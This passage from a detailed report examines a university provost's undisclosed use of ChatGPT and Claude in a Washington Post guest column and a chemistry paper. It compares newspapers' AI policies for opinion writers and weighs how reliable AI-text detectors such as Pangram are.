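> In preparing and revising this article, the author used Claude (Anthropic) to edit the manuscript substantially, to troubleshoot errors in the accompanying code, and to generate and revise figures, including the layout of Figure 5. He also asked Claude to comment on the manuscript as a referee would and to check it for scientific problems. He used ChatGPT (OpenAI) to refine the language and exposition, to review the Python code and its documentation, and to check the manuscript, Supporting Information and figures for consistency. Both tools drafted versions of the reply to reviewers. The author takes full responsibility for the content of the article.

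Parts of this go further than the rule requires. He did not have to mention the reply to the reviewers, and he had to mention Claude's comments only if they affected the paper. The sentence on substantial editing is the most clearly required. A line such as "The author used AI to improve the language" would not have been enough, because it describes the exempt kind of editing and omits the figures.

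Schnell would also have needed to say whether either tool influenced a key argument or conclusion, and how he checked its work. The public record contains neither fact. If it was true, he could have written that he had read every change Claude listed, rerun the code and found that the conclusions stayed the same. His request for a list of changes suggests that he meant to check them, but does not prove that he did.

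The statement would have belonged in the first version he submitted, covering whatever he had done with AI by then. He would have updated it when he submitted the revised version.

Disclosure would have been enough for the editing, because Wiley allows authors to have AI edit a manuscript substantially if they say so. It would not have settled the question about the figures, because of the separate ban. Schnell would have needed to ask the editor about any figures that Claude generated. He could have avoided the problem with figure 5 by removing the legend and moving the label himself.

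## The Washington Post's rule for guest writers and how the column broke it

The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". It does not seem to let them use AI and disclose it, whereas ChemSystemsChem's rule allows an author to have Claude rewrite half the prose of a chemistry paper if the author says so. A Post spokesperson pointed Semafor to the Post's policy in August 2026, and the wording appears in beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Semafor's report.

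The rule bans any use of AI, so unlike Wiley's, it has no disclosure threshold. It also doesn't require a notice to readers. The Post relies on the writer's confirmation to enforce the ban, and someone who has used ChatGPT on a column cannot truthfully give that confirmation. He could tell the editor and ask for an exception, which opinion editors may well have the discretion to grant, but the wording does not provide for one.

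It is less clear where guest writers see the rule. The word "confirm" suggests a declaration at submission, perhaps a box on a form or a line in an editor's email. It is also unclear when the Post adopted the rule, but it was probably in force when Schnell submitted his column, since the review in Dartmouth's report focused on texts that were subject to a rule at submission.

### What the wording covers

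Taken literally, "editing software" includes the spelling checker in Microsoft Word, though an editor would be very unlikely to reject a column over that. The phrase may have come from rules about photographs, where "manipulated" and "editing software" are familiar terms and a photographer might have to promise that he hasn't altered a picture in Photoshop. This is a guess, but it would explain why a rule for columnists seems to forbid something that nearly all of them use. If writers break the rule every time they leave the spelling checker on, they may stop taking the confirmation seriously.

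Unlike those borderline cases, ChatGPT is artificial intelligence under any definition. The word "manipulated" is harder to interpret. Applied to a text, it presumably means "changed". Unlike Wiley's rule, the Post's sets no minimum amount of change and does not exempt grammar and spelling. A use of ChatGPT that complies with the journal's rule can therefore break the newspaper's.

| What the writer does | The Post's rule for guests | Wiley's 2026 rule |
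|---|---|---|
| Has ChatGPT list grammar mistakes and corrects them by hand | Unclear, since ChatGPT changed nothing itself | Nothing to disclose |
| Pastes in ChatGPT's corrected version | Barred | Nothing to disclose if it corrected only spelling and grammar |
| Asks ChatGPT for objections and answers them in his own words | Unclear | Probably worth disclosing if a conclusion changed |
| Has ChatGPT rewrite several paragraphs to strengthen the argument | Barred | Allowed with disclosure |
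| Writes in Spanish and has ChatGPT translate | Barred | Allowed with disclosure |
| Has ChatGPT write the first draft | Barred | Allowed with disclosure |

### The separate policy for the Post's own journalism

The Post's policies and standards page has a separate AI policy, easily confused with the rule for guest writers, that covers the newspaper's own work. It allows many uses of AI, which the Post describes as "a tool to support and accelerate our work". Examples include suggesting related content, translating between languages, and sifting through pages of documents or thousands of images. The Post promises to be open about how and when it uses AI, and warns against assuming that the output is accurate.

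A Post reporter can therefore use AI to translate a document from Spanish, but a guest who has AI translate her own column from Spanish can't give the confirmation. The Post has a reasonable case for treating them differently, because it can choose its reporters' tools, check their work and discipline them for misusing AI. With a guest, it usually has only the text and the writer's word.

The Post had also planned to give some outside writers an AI tool of its own. Government Technology's *The Washington Post will let amateur writers submit opinion columns* describes a writing coach called Ember for people who don't write professionally. It would include a tracker showing how strong their story was, a sidebar listing parts of a column such as the "early thesis" and the "memorable ending", and prompts with "developmental questions" from an assistant. According to Azernews, editors would review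 the columns before publishing them outside the main opinion section, in a project called Ripple. It is unclear whether the Post ever launched Ember.

Ember's questions were meant to help people improve an argument, and Schnell said he had used ChatGPT for something similar. So the Post evidently did not think AI help with an argument was always improper. But with Ember, the Post would have known about the help, chosen the tool and kept the results separate from its regular columns. Schnell's column ran as an ordinary guest column, so the stricter rule applied.

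### Schnell's account of writing the column

Schnell told Semafor, "I wrote this essay based on my own thinking." He said he then used ChatGPT to "refine a few arguments", look for mistakes in grammar and "submit it" to the Post. He added that the piece "went through multiple rounds of edits by the Post".

Taken literally, his wording means that ChatGPT also submitted the column. This is possible, since some AI tools can fill in forms and send emails, but he more likely meant that he submitted it himself.

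On this account, Schnell wrote a complete essay before using ChatGPT. If so, AI did not "create" the column, and the only remaining question is whether it "manipulated" the text.

He defended himself in more general terms to the student newspaper in September. Palmer quotes him as saying that large language models were "assistive tools" that do not "identify the problem, design the research project" or guarantee that results and conclusions are valid. Most of that list is about research and has little to do with a newspaper column, and it leaves open who wrote the sentences.

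Schnell's claim about his own thinking is believable, because he had worked on AI policy at Dartmouth for a year and had good reason to have his own views about degrees and cheating. The word "few" is harder to accept, because Pangram's score of 100 percent for the column does not fit well with light changes to an essay he had already written. However, a detector's score needs other evidence to support it.

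If he had pasted in a finished draft and taken back a handful of changes, his chat logs would have been the best evidence in his favour. He may have had reasons unrelated to the column for withholding the logs of his personal accounts, since people put all sorts of private matters into ChatGPT. But without them, his claim that ChatGPT made only limited changes rests on his word.

### Why refining an argument matters

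Schnell very probably broke the Post's rule even if he did exactly what he told Semafor and nothing more.

Suppose a mayor writes a column arguing that her city should make its buses free, and she asks ChatGPT to refine the argument. ChatGPT's reply includes the objection that free fares may mainly attract people who would otherwise have walked, and a new paragraph that limits the proposal to teenagers and pensioners. She pastes the paragraph in. She has changed perhaps eighty words out of eight hundred, but the column now makes a different proposal and answers an objection she had not thought of. ChatGPT has manipulated the submission in a way that matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether the mayor has thought the policy through.

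Readers of a guest column have mainly its reasoning and the writer's name to judge it by, whereas readers of a chemistry paper can examine the data and methods and repeat the calculation. The Post's readers had some reason to care what Schnell thought about degrees because, as provost, he was in charge of academic standards at a university. If ChatGPT supplied part of the reasoning, his position gave it an authority it would not have had under ChatGPT's name.

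For this reason, Schnell's phrase would have caused him trouble even under a milder rule. A newspaper that exempted grammar and spelling, as Wiley does, would have accepted the second use he mentioned. It could still have objected to the first, because refining an argument goes beyond language editing when it changes what the writer claims or how he supports it.

Schnell's best defence would be that ChatGPT only advised him. If he asked it where his argument was weak and then rewrote the passage himself, AI arguably neither created nor manipulated the submission. But he said that he used ChatGPT to refine the arguments, which more naturally means that it worked on the text. He also used it to check the grammar, which people commonly do by pasting in a draft and copying out the corrected version. The defence would need evidence from the logs that he did not use ChatGPT in either of these ways.

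One could also fairly criticize the rule because a colleague could have improved the same arguments over lunch, and no one would have expected the writer to confirm that this had not happened. The Post's own editors did something similar in their rounds of edits. But this criticism does not help someone who had to confirm that he had complied with the rule.

### The objection to "100% AI-written"

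Schnell told the student newspaper that describing his essay as "100% AI-written" was "not accurate". He has a point about the phrase, because Pangram tested the published text, which the Post's editors had worked on, so some of the words were probably theirs. A detector also can't show whose idea a sentence expresses. If a writer dictates a detailed outline and ChatGPT turns it into prose, the prose may be entirely AI-written even though the thinking is mostly the writer's.

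He also told Semafor that detectors are biased against non-native English speakers like him. That could be a serious objection if the score were the only evidence against him.

However, the percentage makes no difference under the Post's rule. A writer who let ChatGPT change even a twentieth of the column could not give the confirmation. Schnell disputed how much AI he had used after he had already told a reporter that he had used it. Since the committee used no detector, disproving the score would not have affected its finding.

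### The committee's finding

The committee found that Schnell "failed to disclose his use of AI" to the newspaper and called this a "clear violation" of the Post's stated policy. Its summary used the word "clear" only for the Post violation. The difference is justified because the journal's rule, unlike the Post's, requires a judgement about whether the editing was substantial.

The summary is also more cautious about the column, mentioning only that Schnell used AI and did not disclose it. It links AI that "meaningfully" altered his writing to the other breach, of a publication's requirement. Later the report introduces both breaches together with the finding that he used AI to "materially alter his published work". ABC News took the broader view and reported that AI had shaped his writing, including the column. Undisclosed use is enough for a breach, regardless of how many of the column's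 sentences came from ChatGPT.

The committee did not have Schnell's personal chat logs, so the obvious evidence is what he told Semafor. The committee may also have had other evidence, such as emails or Claude logs that dealt with the column, and Schnell gave it his Dartmouth laptop to inspect. But a public admission that he used ChatGPT on the arguments would have been enough on its own.

An interview with Schnell could have cleared up much of what remains uncertain, including which arguments ChatGPT refined and what he had confirmed to the Post. He was not available when the committee asked to meet him and did not suggest another time. The committee acknowledged that information he had not provided might have added to its findings. Such information would probably have reversed this finding only if it showed that the Post had known about and agreed to his use of ChatGPT, or that he had not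 used ChatGPT on the text.

The committee's word "disclose" doesn't quite fit the Post's rule, which bars AI use even if the writer discloses it. The committee most likely thought the confirmation was when Schnell should have told the Post about ChatGPT. The policy may also contain a disclosure requirement that the spokesperson did not quote, but Schnell did not comply in either case.

In Dartmouth College's letter announcing the resignation, Beilock wrote that leaders must "model the transparency and human judgment" they expect of students and scholars. Disclosing the AI use would have dealt with most of the problem at ChemSystemsChem, but at the Post it would probably have led an editor to turn the column down or ask Schnell to rewrite it without ChatGPT.

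### What the Post asked and how it responded

Under its policy, the Post should have obtained Schnell's confirmation before it published the column on 9 August. It is not clear whether it did. If he gave the confirmation, his own account contradicts it, and he made a false statement to the newspaper, which is worse than leaving something out. If the Post never asked him, it failed to follow its own procedure and he has a better excuse, although he would still have been responsible for following any rule he had been shown.

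A false confirmation need not have been a deliberate lie. People agree to terms without reading them, and Schnell seems to have thought of his ChatGPT use as polishing. He also told Semafor about it freely, which would be strange if he remembered promising the Post that he had used no AI. But Semafor was investigating AI-written columns and had a detector's score for his, so a complete denial would have been risky. Someone who knew he had used a lot of AI help might also admit to a little.

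The Post had several chances to ask him during editing, but the responsibility was still his, because the editors could see his drafts but not his chat log. An editor who queries a claim learns whether the writer can defend it, but not where it came from.

When Semafor asked about its results, the Post's spokesperson referred to the policy and did not comment on the 17 guest articles from a single month that Pangram had flagged as partly or wholly AI-written. The policy has no threshold, so even a partly AI-written column breaches it. If Pangram was right about all 17, the Post had published 17 breaches. Some may have been false positives, human-written texts that Pangram wrongly labelled as AI. The Post could have asked the writers how they had worked, and it may have done so privately.

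As of early December 2026, the Post was not known to have added an editor's note to Schnell's column, withdrawn it or changed its rule for guests. The Financial Times had added a note to a guest column in August after readers asked whether AI had written it. The Post could have written one from what Schnell had said publicly:

> After publication, the author said that he had used ChatGPT to refine some of the arguments in this column and to check its grammar. The Post requires guest writers to confirm that they have not used artificial intelligence to create or manipulate their submissions.

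The Post could publish such a note without deciding whether Pangram's score was right. It might still be reluctant to, because readers would then ask about the other 16 articles.

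## How other newspapers' rules would treat the same conduct

Schnell would probably have broken no rule if he had sent the same column to The Wall Street Journal, which lets guest writers use AI without disclosing it. At The New York Times he would have broken a rule even stricter than the Post's.

Publishing the column in the Journal would also have changed the committee's findings. The committee looked closely only at texts whose publishers barred AI or required disclosure, so it would not have examined the column closely, and the chemistry article would have been the only breach it established. Pangram would have given the column much the same score in any newspaper, and students could still have complained that the provost was following an easier rule than theirs.

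### The Wall Street Journal and the Druckenmiller column

On Monday 24 August 2026, two days before Semafor reported on Schnell, the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by Stanley Druckenmiller, a billionaire investor who once ran the hedge fund Duquesne Capital. He criticized US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's intervention in the bond market, which was news in itself because he had been Bessent's mentor. But many readers thought the prose sounded like a chatbot's. Pachal (2026), in *The Druckenmiller op-ed proves AI detection was never the point*, reports that the economist Claudia Sahm ran the op-ed through Pangram and posted that it had classified the entire text as machine-written.

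Druckenmiller readily confirmed it to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. He said he wrote "everything using AI now", for the same reason he used a calculator for mathematics. Pachal reports that Druckenmiller had vetted the piece and stood by all the words. *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes him as adding, "My name is on the piece."

The Journal said that Druckenmiller had not violated its policies, and it did not add a note to his column. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports the reasons that Paul Gigot, the editorial page editor, gave on 25 August. Gigot called AI a "fact of modern life" that people would use for research, grammar, editing and more. The Journal's concern was whether a contribution "reflects an author's original argument" and whether the author had "the standing and credibility to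 make it". He said that the paper had long known Druckenmiller and that "nobody can doubt" the op-ed was what he really thought.

Gigot also wrote a follow-up column. *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him saying that "it wouldn't be honest for me to grandstand" that contributors never use AI. He was defending one column, but he described his test as applying to contributors in general, so it is reasonable to treat it as the opinion page's rule.

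Gigot asked whether the argument was original to the author, but answered that the opinion was genuine, which is not quite the same thing. Someone can sincerely hold an opinion and still have got the argument for it from a chatbot. For example, the mayor who pastes in ChatGPT's proposal to limit free buses to teenagers and pensioners may believe every word of it even though she didn't come up with it.

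It is unclear how much of this applies to Druckenmiller. Harrison Dupré writes that AI helped him form his argument, while in most other accounts it helped him draft or write the piece. According to one passage, if 30-year government bonds had to yield 5.5% to find buyers, "that isn't a crisis. It is an invoice." The metaphor is part of the argument, because it presents the higher interest rate as a bill the government owes for its borrowing and not as a fault for the Treasury to fix. If a chatbot came up with it, the chatbot contributed more than a calculator would. Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* similarly objects to Druckenmiller's comparison of AI to a calculator, because a calculator cannot build a complex financial model or decide which assumptions to make. Its writer, Susie Banikarim, did not blame Druckenmiller, who probably assumed that an editor would have told him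 if AI was a problem.

Schnell would probably have passed Gigot's test. He said the essay came from his own thinking, and a provost has obvious standing to write about degrees. By his own account, he also used AI less than Druckenmiller did. An argument that ChatGPT refined may no longer be the author's original argument, but Gigot accepted editing "and more" without setting a limit. An editor who had not known Schnell for years would have had less reason to believe him.

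Some of the Journal's newsroom staff and its union raised concerns about the precedent set by the decision, according to LoGiurato (2026) in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, while Gigot dismissed critics as "media hall monitors". The newsroom, which has separate standards from the opinion page, uses AI for data-driven investigations, summaries and translation, and promises that a journalist will review any work with "AI inputs" before publication. It also lists transparency among its values, whereas the opinion page did not tell readers about Druckenmiller's AI use even after he confirmed it.

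Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, objects that society accepts AI writing from Druckenmiller but treats it as an embarrassing scandal for other people. Schnell's resignation seven weeks later seems to fit that complaint, but part of the difference is that Druckenmiller broke no rules and had no university president or faculty to answer to. The complaint does apply to Gigot's test, because writers the editors already know can most easily show "standing and credibility." A retired teacher with an equally good argument would have more trouble.

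### The New York Times and the Alpert essay

In May 2026 the Times issued guidance that forbids contributing writers to use generative AI "to create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the guidance followed several disputes. One concerned a writer's use of AI to edit a personal essay for the paper's "Modern Love" column. In a more serious case, a freelancer used AI to generate a book review, and the Times published the result, which was heavily plagiarized from a review in The Guardian.

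Both uses that Schnell described to Semafor are on that list, because refining an argument is improving it and checking grammar is cleaning up or editing. The word "guide" also rules out his best defence at the Post, that ChatGPT might only have advised him. A writer who asks ChatGPT for the strongest objection to her column, then rewrites a paragraph herself in response, has arguably let it guide her.

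The Times's rule is narrower in one respect, because it covers generative AI while the Post's also mentions "editing software". An old-fashioned spelling checker therefore falls outside the Times's rule. Newer checkers are harder to classify because some use generative AI to suggest whole phrases.

The first well-known dispute under the new guidance concerns a writer who denies using AI at all. On 25 November 2026 the Times published an essay by Jonathan Alpert, a psychotherapist, who argued against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted results from Pangram, which rated more than 70 percent of the text as AI-generated. Harrison Dupré ran the same text through Pangram and got the same result, which confirms that the readers reported the score correctly but is not independent evidence of AI use.

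Alpert told her he had not used AI to write this essay or any of his other articles. He said he knew about the paper's policy and had revised the essay several times with its editors. He suspected some of the criticism was politically motivated. When she asked whether he had used AI to generate or edit any of the published text, he answered, "I wrote the article myself," and added that he sometimes accepted automatic spelling and grammar suggestions in his email or word processor.

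That last answer is less direct than his denial about writing, and the difference could matter under a rule that bars editing and cleaning up with AI. But he did not admit to anything more than accepting a spelling suggestion, which is very different from having a chatbot write most of an essay.

The strongest evidence against him is a comparison with his older work. Harrison Dupré found that Pangram rated pieces he published in the 2010s, including one in the Times in 2012, as entirely human-written, but rated more than 90 percent of the text in several of his 2026 articles as AI-generated. If his natural style triggered false positives, Pangram should probably have flagged the older pieces too. Alpert replied that he couldn't explain the discrepancy, but that his writing had changed over two decades and many editors had shaped it. That is possible, and the comparison does not prove he used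 AI.

The Times did not respond to Harrison Dupré's request for comment. Its decision would be much easier in a case like Schnell's, because a writer who says he used ChatGPT on his arguments has admitted breaking the rule. In Alpert's case, the editors have a detector's score and his denial. He has also written recently for the Journal's opinion page, where even an accurate score would not show he had done anything wrong.

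### What other opinion editors told Nieman Lab

After Gigot's defence, Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, asked the opinion editors of 24 prominent US newspapers whether they would take the same approach. Abu-Fadel reports that none of those who replied would, but does not say how many replied. The Media Copilot, the website that published Abu-Fadel's summary, drafted it with AI and had human editors revise it, so its short paraphrases may leave out conditions that the opinion editors attached.

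The Journal's position was unusual among the editors who answered, but it may be more common overall than their answers indicate. Editors who quietly accept AI-written columns had little reason to say so in the week when the Journal was being criticized for it.

The editors who answered disagreed about how much help a writer may get from AI. The table applies their positions to the column as Schnell described it, with the Journal and the Times for comparison.

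| Newspaper | What it accepts from guest writers | Schnell's column, on his own account |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | AI help, without disclosure | Probably acceptable |
| The Oregonian | Its editor finds a ban on polishing hard to justify, but rejects an AI-made argument or draft | Uncertain: it depends on how far ChatGPT changed the arguments |
| Los Angeles Times | AI for research and reporting, but no generated text | A breach if any of ChatGPT's wording went into the column |
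| USA Today | Basic spelling and grammar checks only | The grammar check passes, but refining arguments does not |
| Chicago Tribune | "Human opinions, crafted and honed by humans" | Very probably a breach, since refining is honing |
| The New York Times | No generative AI, even for cleaning up | A breach |

The Los Angeles Times and USA Today restrict different uses of AI. A guest writer who asks ChatGPT to find figures on rents in five cities, then writes every sentence herself, would be following the Los Angeles Times's rules, but USA Today would apparently object to the research. If she did the research herself and pasted in sentences whose grammar ChatGPT had corrected, USA Today would allow it, but the Los Angeles Times might count those sentences as generated text.

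Helen Jung of The Oregonian was willing to tolerate some AI help because newspapers already publish columns that communications staff write or heavily edit for executives and public officials. She thought it would be hard to allow that while stopping ordinary contributors from polishing their own writing with AI. But she thought the argument and the draft should come from the writer.

Ghostwriting is an awkward precedent for any newspaper that bans AI. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) notes that junior staff and outside PR firms have long written columns for prominent people. Kennedy dislikes both practices in *AI commentaries are an abomination* (2026) and blames the "slipshod standards" of opinion pages. If a press officer had turned Schnell's notes into a column, most readers would never have known, and a rule that mentions only AI and software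 would not have stopped it. Jung's position would be more consistent if she applied it to press officers too, but editors would then have to reject many senators' ghostwritten columns.

### Three types of rule and what an editor has to verify

A newspaper can ban AI, require writers to disclose it, or permit it without disclosure. The Post, the Times and the Chicago Tribune ban it. USA Today and the Los Angeles Times have partial bans, and Jung's position is close to one. The Journal permits AI. Abu-Fadel does not attribute a disclosure rule to any of the newspapers, although some of Gigot's critics wanted one. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed the AI use. The investor Jason Calacanis wanted the disclosure in the column's first sentence.

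Under a ban, an editor has to verify that a writer working alone did not use AI. Megan Schrader of The Denver Post screens letters and columns with Grammarly's AI detector, but is certain that the paper has unknowingly published AI-written work. Jung has tried detectors and does not find them especially reliable. Brandon McGinley, who edited the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's opinion pages before the paper dropped them, said that his team of two had relied on "gut".

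Editors could also ask for earlier drafts or a file's version history. A history that shows the column growing over three days, with false starts and deleted paragraphs, would support a writer's denial, although a determined cheat could retype a chatbot's text in stages. Alpert complained that writers may now have to document how they work in case someone accuses them. Under a strict ban, doing so is probably sensible.

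Partial bans add a second problem because the editor has to find out what the AI did as well as whether the writer used it. A writer's admission of using ChatGPT would settle the matter at the Times. At USA Today, the editor would have to ask whether it corrected a comma or rewrote the conclusion, and decide whether to believe the answer.

Under a disclosure rule, the editor has to check that the writer's statement is true and complete. A statement makes this easier, because the editor can ask which paragraphs ChatGPT changed and judge whether the result is still worth publishing. If the writer says nothing, the editor is no better off than under a ban. Schnell talked openly to Semafor about using ChatGPT, so he might have accepted a one-line notice in the Post, but ChemSystemsChem had this kind of rule and his disclosure there was late and incomplete.

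Permitting AI use mostly shifts the checking from the text to the author. Suppose a nurse submits a column about staffing on night shifts. The editor can confirm where she works and phone her to ask her to defend the main claim, which should be enough to establish her standing and that she means what she wrote. The editor would find it as hard to verify that the argument was originally hers as to verify anything under a ban, so taking that part of Gigot's test seriously would require the same drafts and chat logs. The editor would still have to check the column for errors and copied passages, because a writer can sincerely agree with every sentence a chatbot gives her without knowing that some of them came from The Guardian.

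## How undisclosed AI use is detected and proved

An editor who suspects that a writer used AI can run the text through an AI detector, ask the writer, or try to see the chat log. Journalists tested Schnell's writing with a detector and asked him about the results, and he admitted using AI to some extent. The committee then read the logs of his Dartmouth Claude account.

How much this evidence proves depends on the rule. The Post bars any AI changes to a guest column, so evidence that ChatGPT rewrote one paragraph is enough to show a breach. Wiley doesn't require authors to disclose general AI editing, so for the chemistry article someone had to establish how much the AI had done.

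| Evidence | For a breach of the Post's rule | For a breach of the journal's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Detector score | Good grounds for suspicion, especially near 100% | Weak alone, because editing that the rule exempts can also produce a high score |
| The author's admission | Enough, if he admits that AI changed the text | Enough only if he admits to more than general editing |
| Chat log | Enough, if the AI's wording went into the column | Usually the best evidence, because it records what he asked the AI to do |

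### How Pangram classifies a text

Pangram is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. The Dartmouth, citing the company's website, describes it as a neural network built on a large language model. The company trains it on two collections of documents, one written by people and one generated by AI. During training, such a network predicts which collection a passage came from and is adjusted slightly after each wrong prediction. After enough examples, it learns patterns of wording that are more common in one collection than in the other.

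Readers who spot AI writing by eye usually rely on a few patterns. Semafor pointed to a line in Druckenmiller's column, "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management," as typical of AI, but a person could easily have written it. A classifier can combine many weak signs, so it can do better than a reader with a list of suspicious phrases. But because each score combines so many signs, nobody can fully explain it to the writer.

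Pangram's score, which is easy to misread, estimates how much of a text is AI-generated. Pangram labels the whole text "AI" if that share is above 80%, and otherwise "Mixed" or "Human", according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), a study of university applications. Unlike its competitor GPTZero, Pangram does not give a confidence level for its label on a whole document.

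If Pangram classifies seven of a column's eight equal-length passages as AI-generated, the column scores 87.5% and gets the label "AI". That score is the share of the text classified as AI-generated, not the probability that the writer used AI or the share of the thinking that AI did. Schnell's 100% means that Pangram classified no part of his column as human-written.

Max Spero, who co-founded Pangram in 2023, compares it to the test for telling people from machines in a Philip K. Dick novel. "We're detecting whether something is an android or a human," he said in *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). The comparison fits an essay that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request better than it fits a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot then revised, which is what Schnell says his column was.

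### Semafor's 310 guest articles

Semafor used Pangram to test 310 guest articles that the Post, the Journal and the Times had published over about a month. Pangram rated ten as at least 80% AI. Semafor counted another 40 as partly AI-generated and the remaining 260 as entirely human.

Semafor attributed 17 of the 50 flagged articles to the Post. It named one Times essay, by Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, and counted 11 others at the Times as partly AI-written. If the Times had no more, the Journal, the only one of the three that permits AI, had about 21. We can't conclude much from these counts without knowing how many guest articles each paper ran.

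A Pangram spokesperson told Semafor that the false positive rate was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose that people had written all 310 articles without any AI. The expected number of false positives is the number of articles multiplied by the error rate. At 1 in 10,000 and at 1 in 100, that gives:

310 × 0.0001 = 0.031

310 × 0.01 = 3.1

Semafor should expect one wrongly flagged article in about 32 batches of this size at the lower rate, and about three per batch at the higher rate.

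If the company's figure is right, Pangram was almost certainly correct about all ten writers. If the false-positive rate is 1 in 100, around three of the ten could be innocent, and the scores would not show which three. Even then, the test would be good evidence that some of the articles contained AI writing, because the chance of ten or more false positives from 310 human-written articles would be less than 1 in 500.

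The 40 partly flagged articles are much weaker evidence. In the admissions study, Pangram had a very low false positive rate for its "AI" label and a much higher one when the researchers also counted "Mixed" as AI use. For illustration, if Pangram wrongly labeled 1 in 20 human-written articles as partly AI, it would mislabel 15 or 16 of the 310. Some of the Post's 17 articles may well be mistakes of this kind.

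### How often Pangram is wrong

Pangram sells AI detection, so it has an obvious interest in the answer. In July 2026 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for it. Requarth, in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, objects that Pangram's chief executive leans into "call-out culture" in a way that benefits the product. He also points out that four people who worked for Pangram helped write a well-known University of Maryland study that used its product to look for AI in American newspapers.

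Pangram tested its own detector and, in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), reported 99% accuracy and a false positive rate a third of GPTZero's. It put the false positive rate of another competitor, Originality.AI, at 9.24% and argued that this was too high for practical use because most documents are human-written. If AI wrote 50 of 1,000 documents, a detector with that error rate would wrongly flag about 88 of the 950 human ones, so most of the documents it flagged would be human-written even if it caught every AI text.

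The best-known outside test of AI detectors is a University of Chicago audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, which *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), from the university's Becker Friedman Institute for Economics, summarizes. Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.AI and an open-source detector on human texts and texts from several AI models, across different genres and lengths. They measured the false positive rate and the false negative rate, which is the share of AI texts that a detector passes as human.

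Both rates depend on how high a detector's score must be before a text counts as AI, and someone has to choose that cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more AI writing but also leads to more false accusations. Jabarian and Imas therefore tested the detectors in two ways. They first used the cut-off that gave each detector the largest gap between the share of AI texts it caught and the share of human texts it wrongly flagged. Then they set a limit on errors in advance, as a university might if it tolerated no more than one false accusation in 200, and checked how well each detector performed within that limit.

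Pangram's false positive and false negative rates were both near zero. The open-source alternative misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated. Pangram also remained largely accurate on passages of fewer than 50 words and on text altered by "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to evade detectors.

Newer tests on human writing agree with the audit:

- *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human-written texts, including research abstracts, news articles and Reddit posts, through Pangram and GPTZero. Neither flagged any of them, and both caught all the text that three recent AI models had written.
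- A professor tested old homework from a communication course in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*. Pangram rated all 278 responses from before ChatGPT's release as human.

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate were 1 in 100, it would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 human texts (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Across both tests, which total 478 texts, that chance falls to about 0.8%. So the true rate is probably below 1 in 100, at least for writing like that in the tests. The tests are far too small to confirm the company's figure of 1 in 10,000, which would take tens of thousands of human texts.

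Schnell's 100% score is therefore unlikely to be a false positive on a column written without AI. By his own account, the column involved AI, and the error rates are less useful for such a case because they come from texts written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI.

### Texts that AI has only edited

In August, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested AI detection on abstracts of published research papers that AI had lightly edited, within what typical guidelines allow. Some abstracts dated from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023 to 2025.

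| Abstracts | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–15, as published | 0% | 0% |
| 2013–15, after light AI editing | 64% | 38% |
| 2023–25, as published | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| 2023–25, after light AI editing | 80% | 49% |

Among the older abstracts, Pangram flagged none of the originals and nearly two-thirds of the edited versions, so the editing caused the flags. The results for the newer originals are harder to interpret because some of their authors had probably used AI already.

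The paper treats these flags on edited text as a risk of false positives, but whether they are false depends on the rule that applies. If a chemist has Claude fix the grammar in her abstract and Pangram flags it, an editor who took the flag as proof of a breach would be wrong, because Wiley does not require her to disclose this use. If a guest columnist at the Post did the same and pasted in the result, the flag would correctly indicate a breach.

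This helps Schnell only to a limited extent. An abstract counted as flagged if its score reached 0.50, a lower threshold than Pangram classifying every part of a column as AI. Light editing often triggers a flag, but the experiment doesn't establish that it often produces a 100% result.

Pangram rated Schnell's emailed statement of 18 September to The Dartmouth "100% AI-written". *Credit Where Credit is Due* (2026), a blog post by The Floating Continent, quotes his explanation that after writing a draft, he accepted "several suggestions (including reworded sentences)" from an AI tool and made minor changes of his own. If that is accurate, a draft written by a person can score 100% after what that person regards as polishing. But the score is also compatible with heavier rewriting, and he may have let the tool change more than he realized or wanted to admit, since accepting several suggestions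 should normally leave some of the original sentences intact.

A similar dispute arose that August, when Pangram flagged an opinion article by Berkeley mathematician Zvezdelina Stankova about students who arrive at the university without middle-school mathematics. She replied that AI had only edited the article and that she had put in 80 hours of her own work, according to The Next Web's *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners*. Pangram could be right about the wording even if she worked those hours, because a detector examines only the finished text.

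Other detectors have the same weakness. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found that Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. It flagged 88% of them after the AI models Mistral or Gemma 3 had slightly polished the text. Polishing by Claude Sonnet 4 made much less difference at the lighter settings, so a writer's risk of being accused may depend partly on which chatbot he used.

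People who deliberately hide their AI use may be harder to catch than honest users. When *Why AI Detection Fails* put AI-written abstracts through a humanizer, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. In the Chicago audit, however, Pangram performed well on humanized text. The two studies probably used different programs, and humanizers may have improved in the ten months between them. Editors should not treat a low score as proof that someone did not use AI.

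### Older writings and the question of bias

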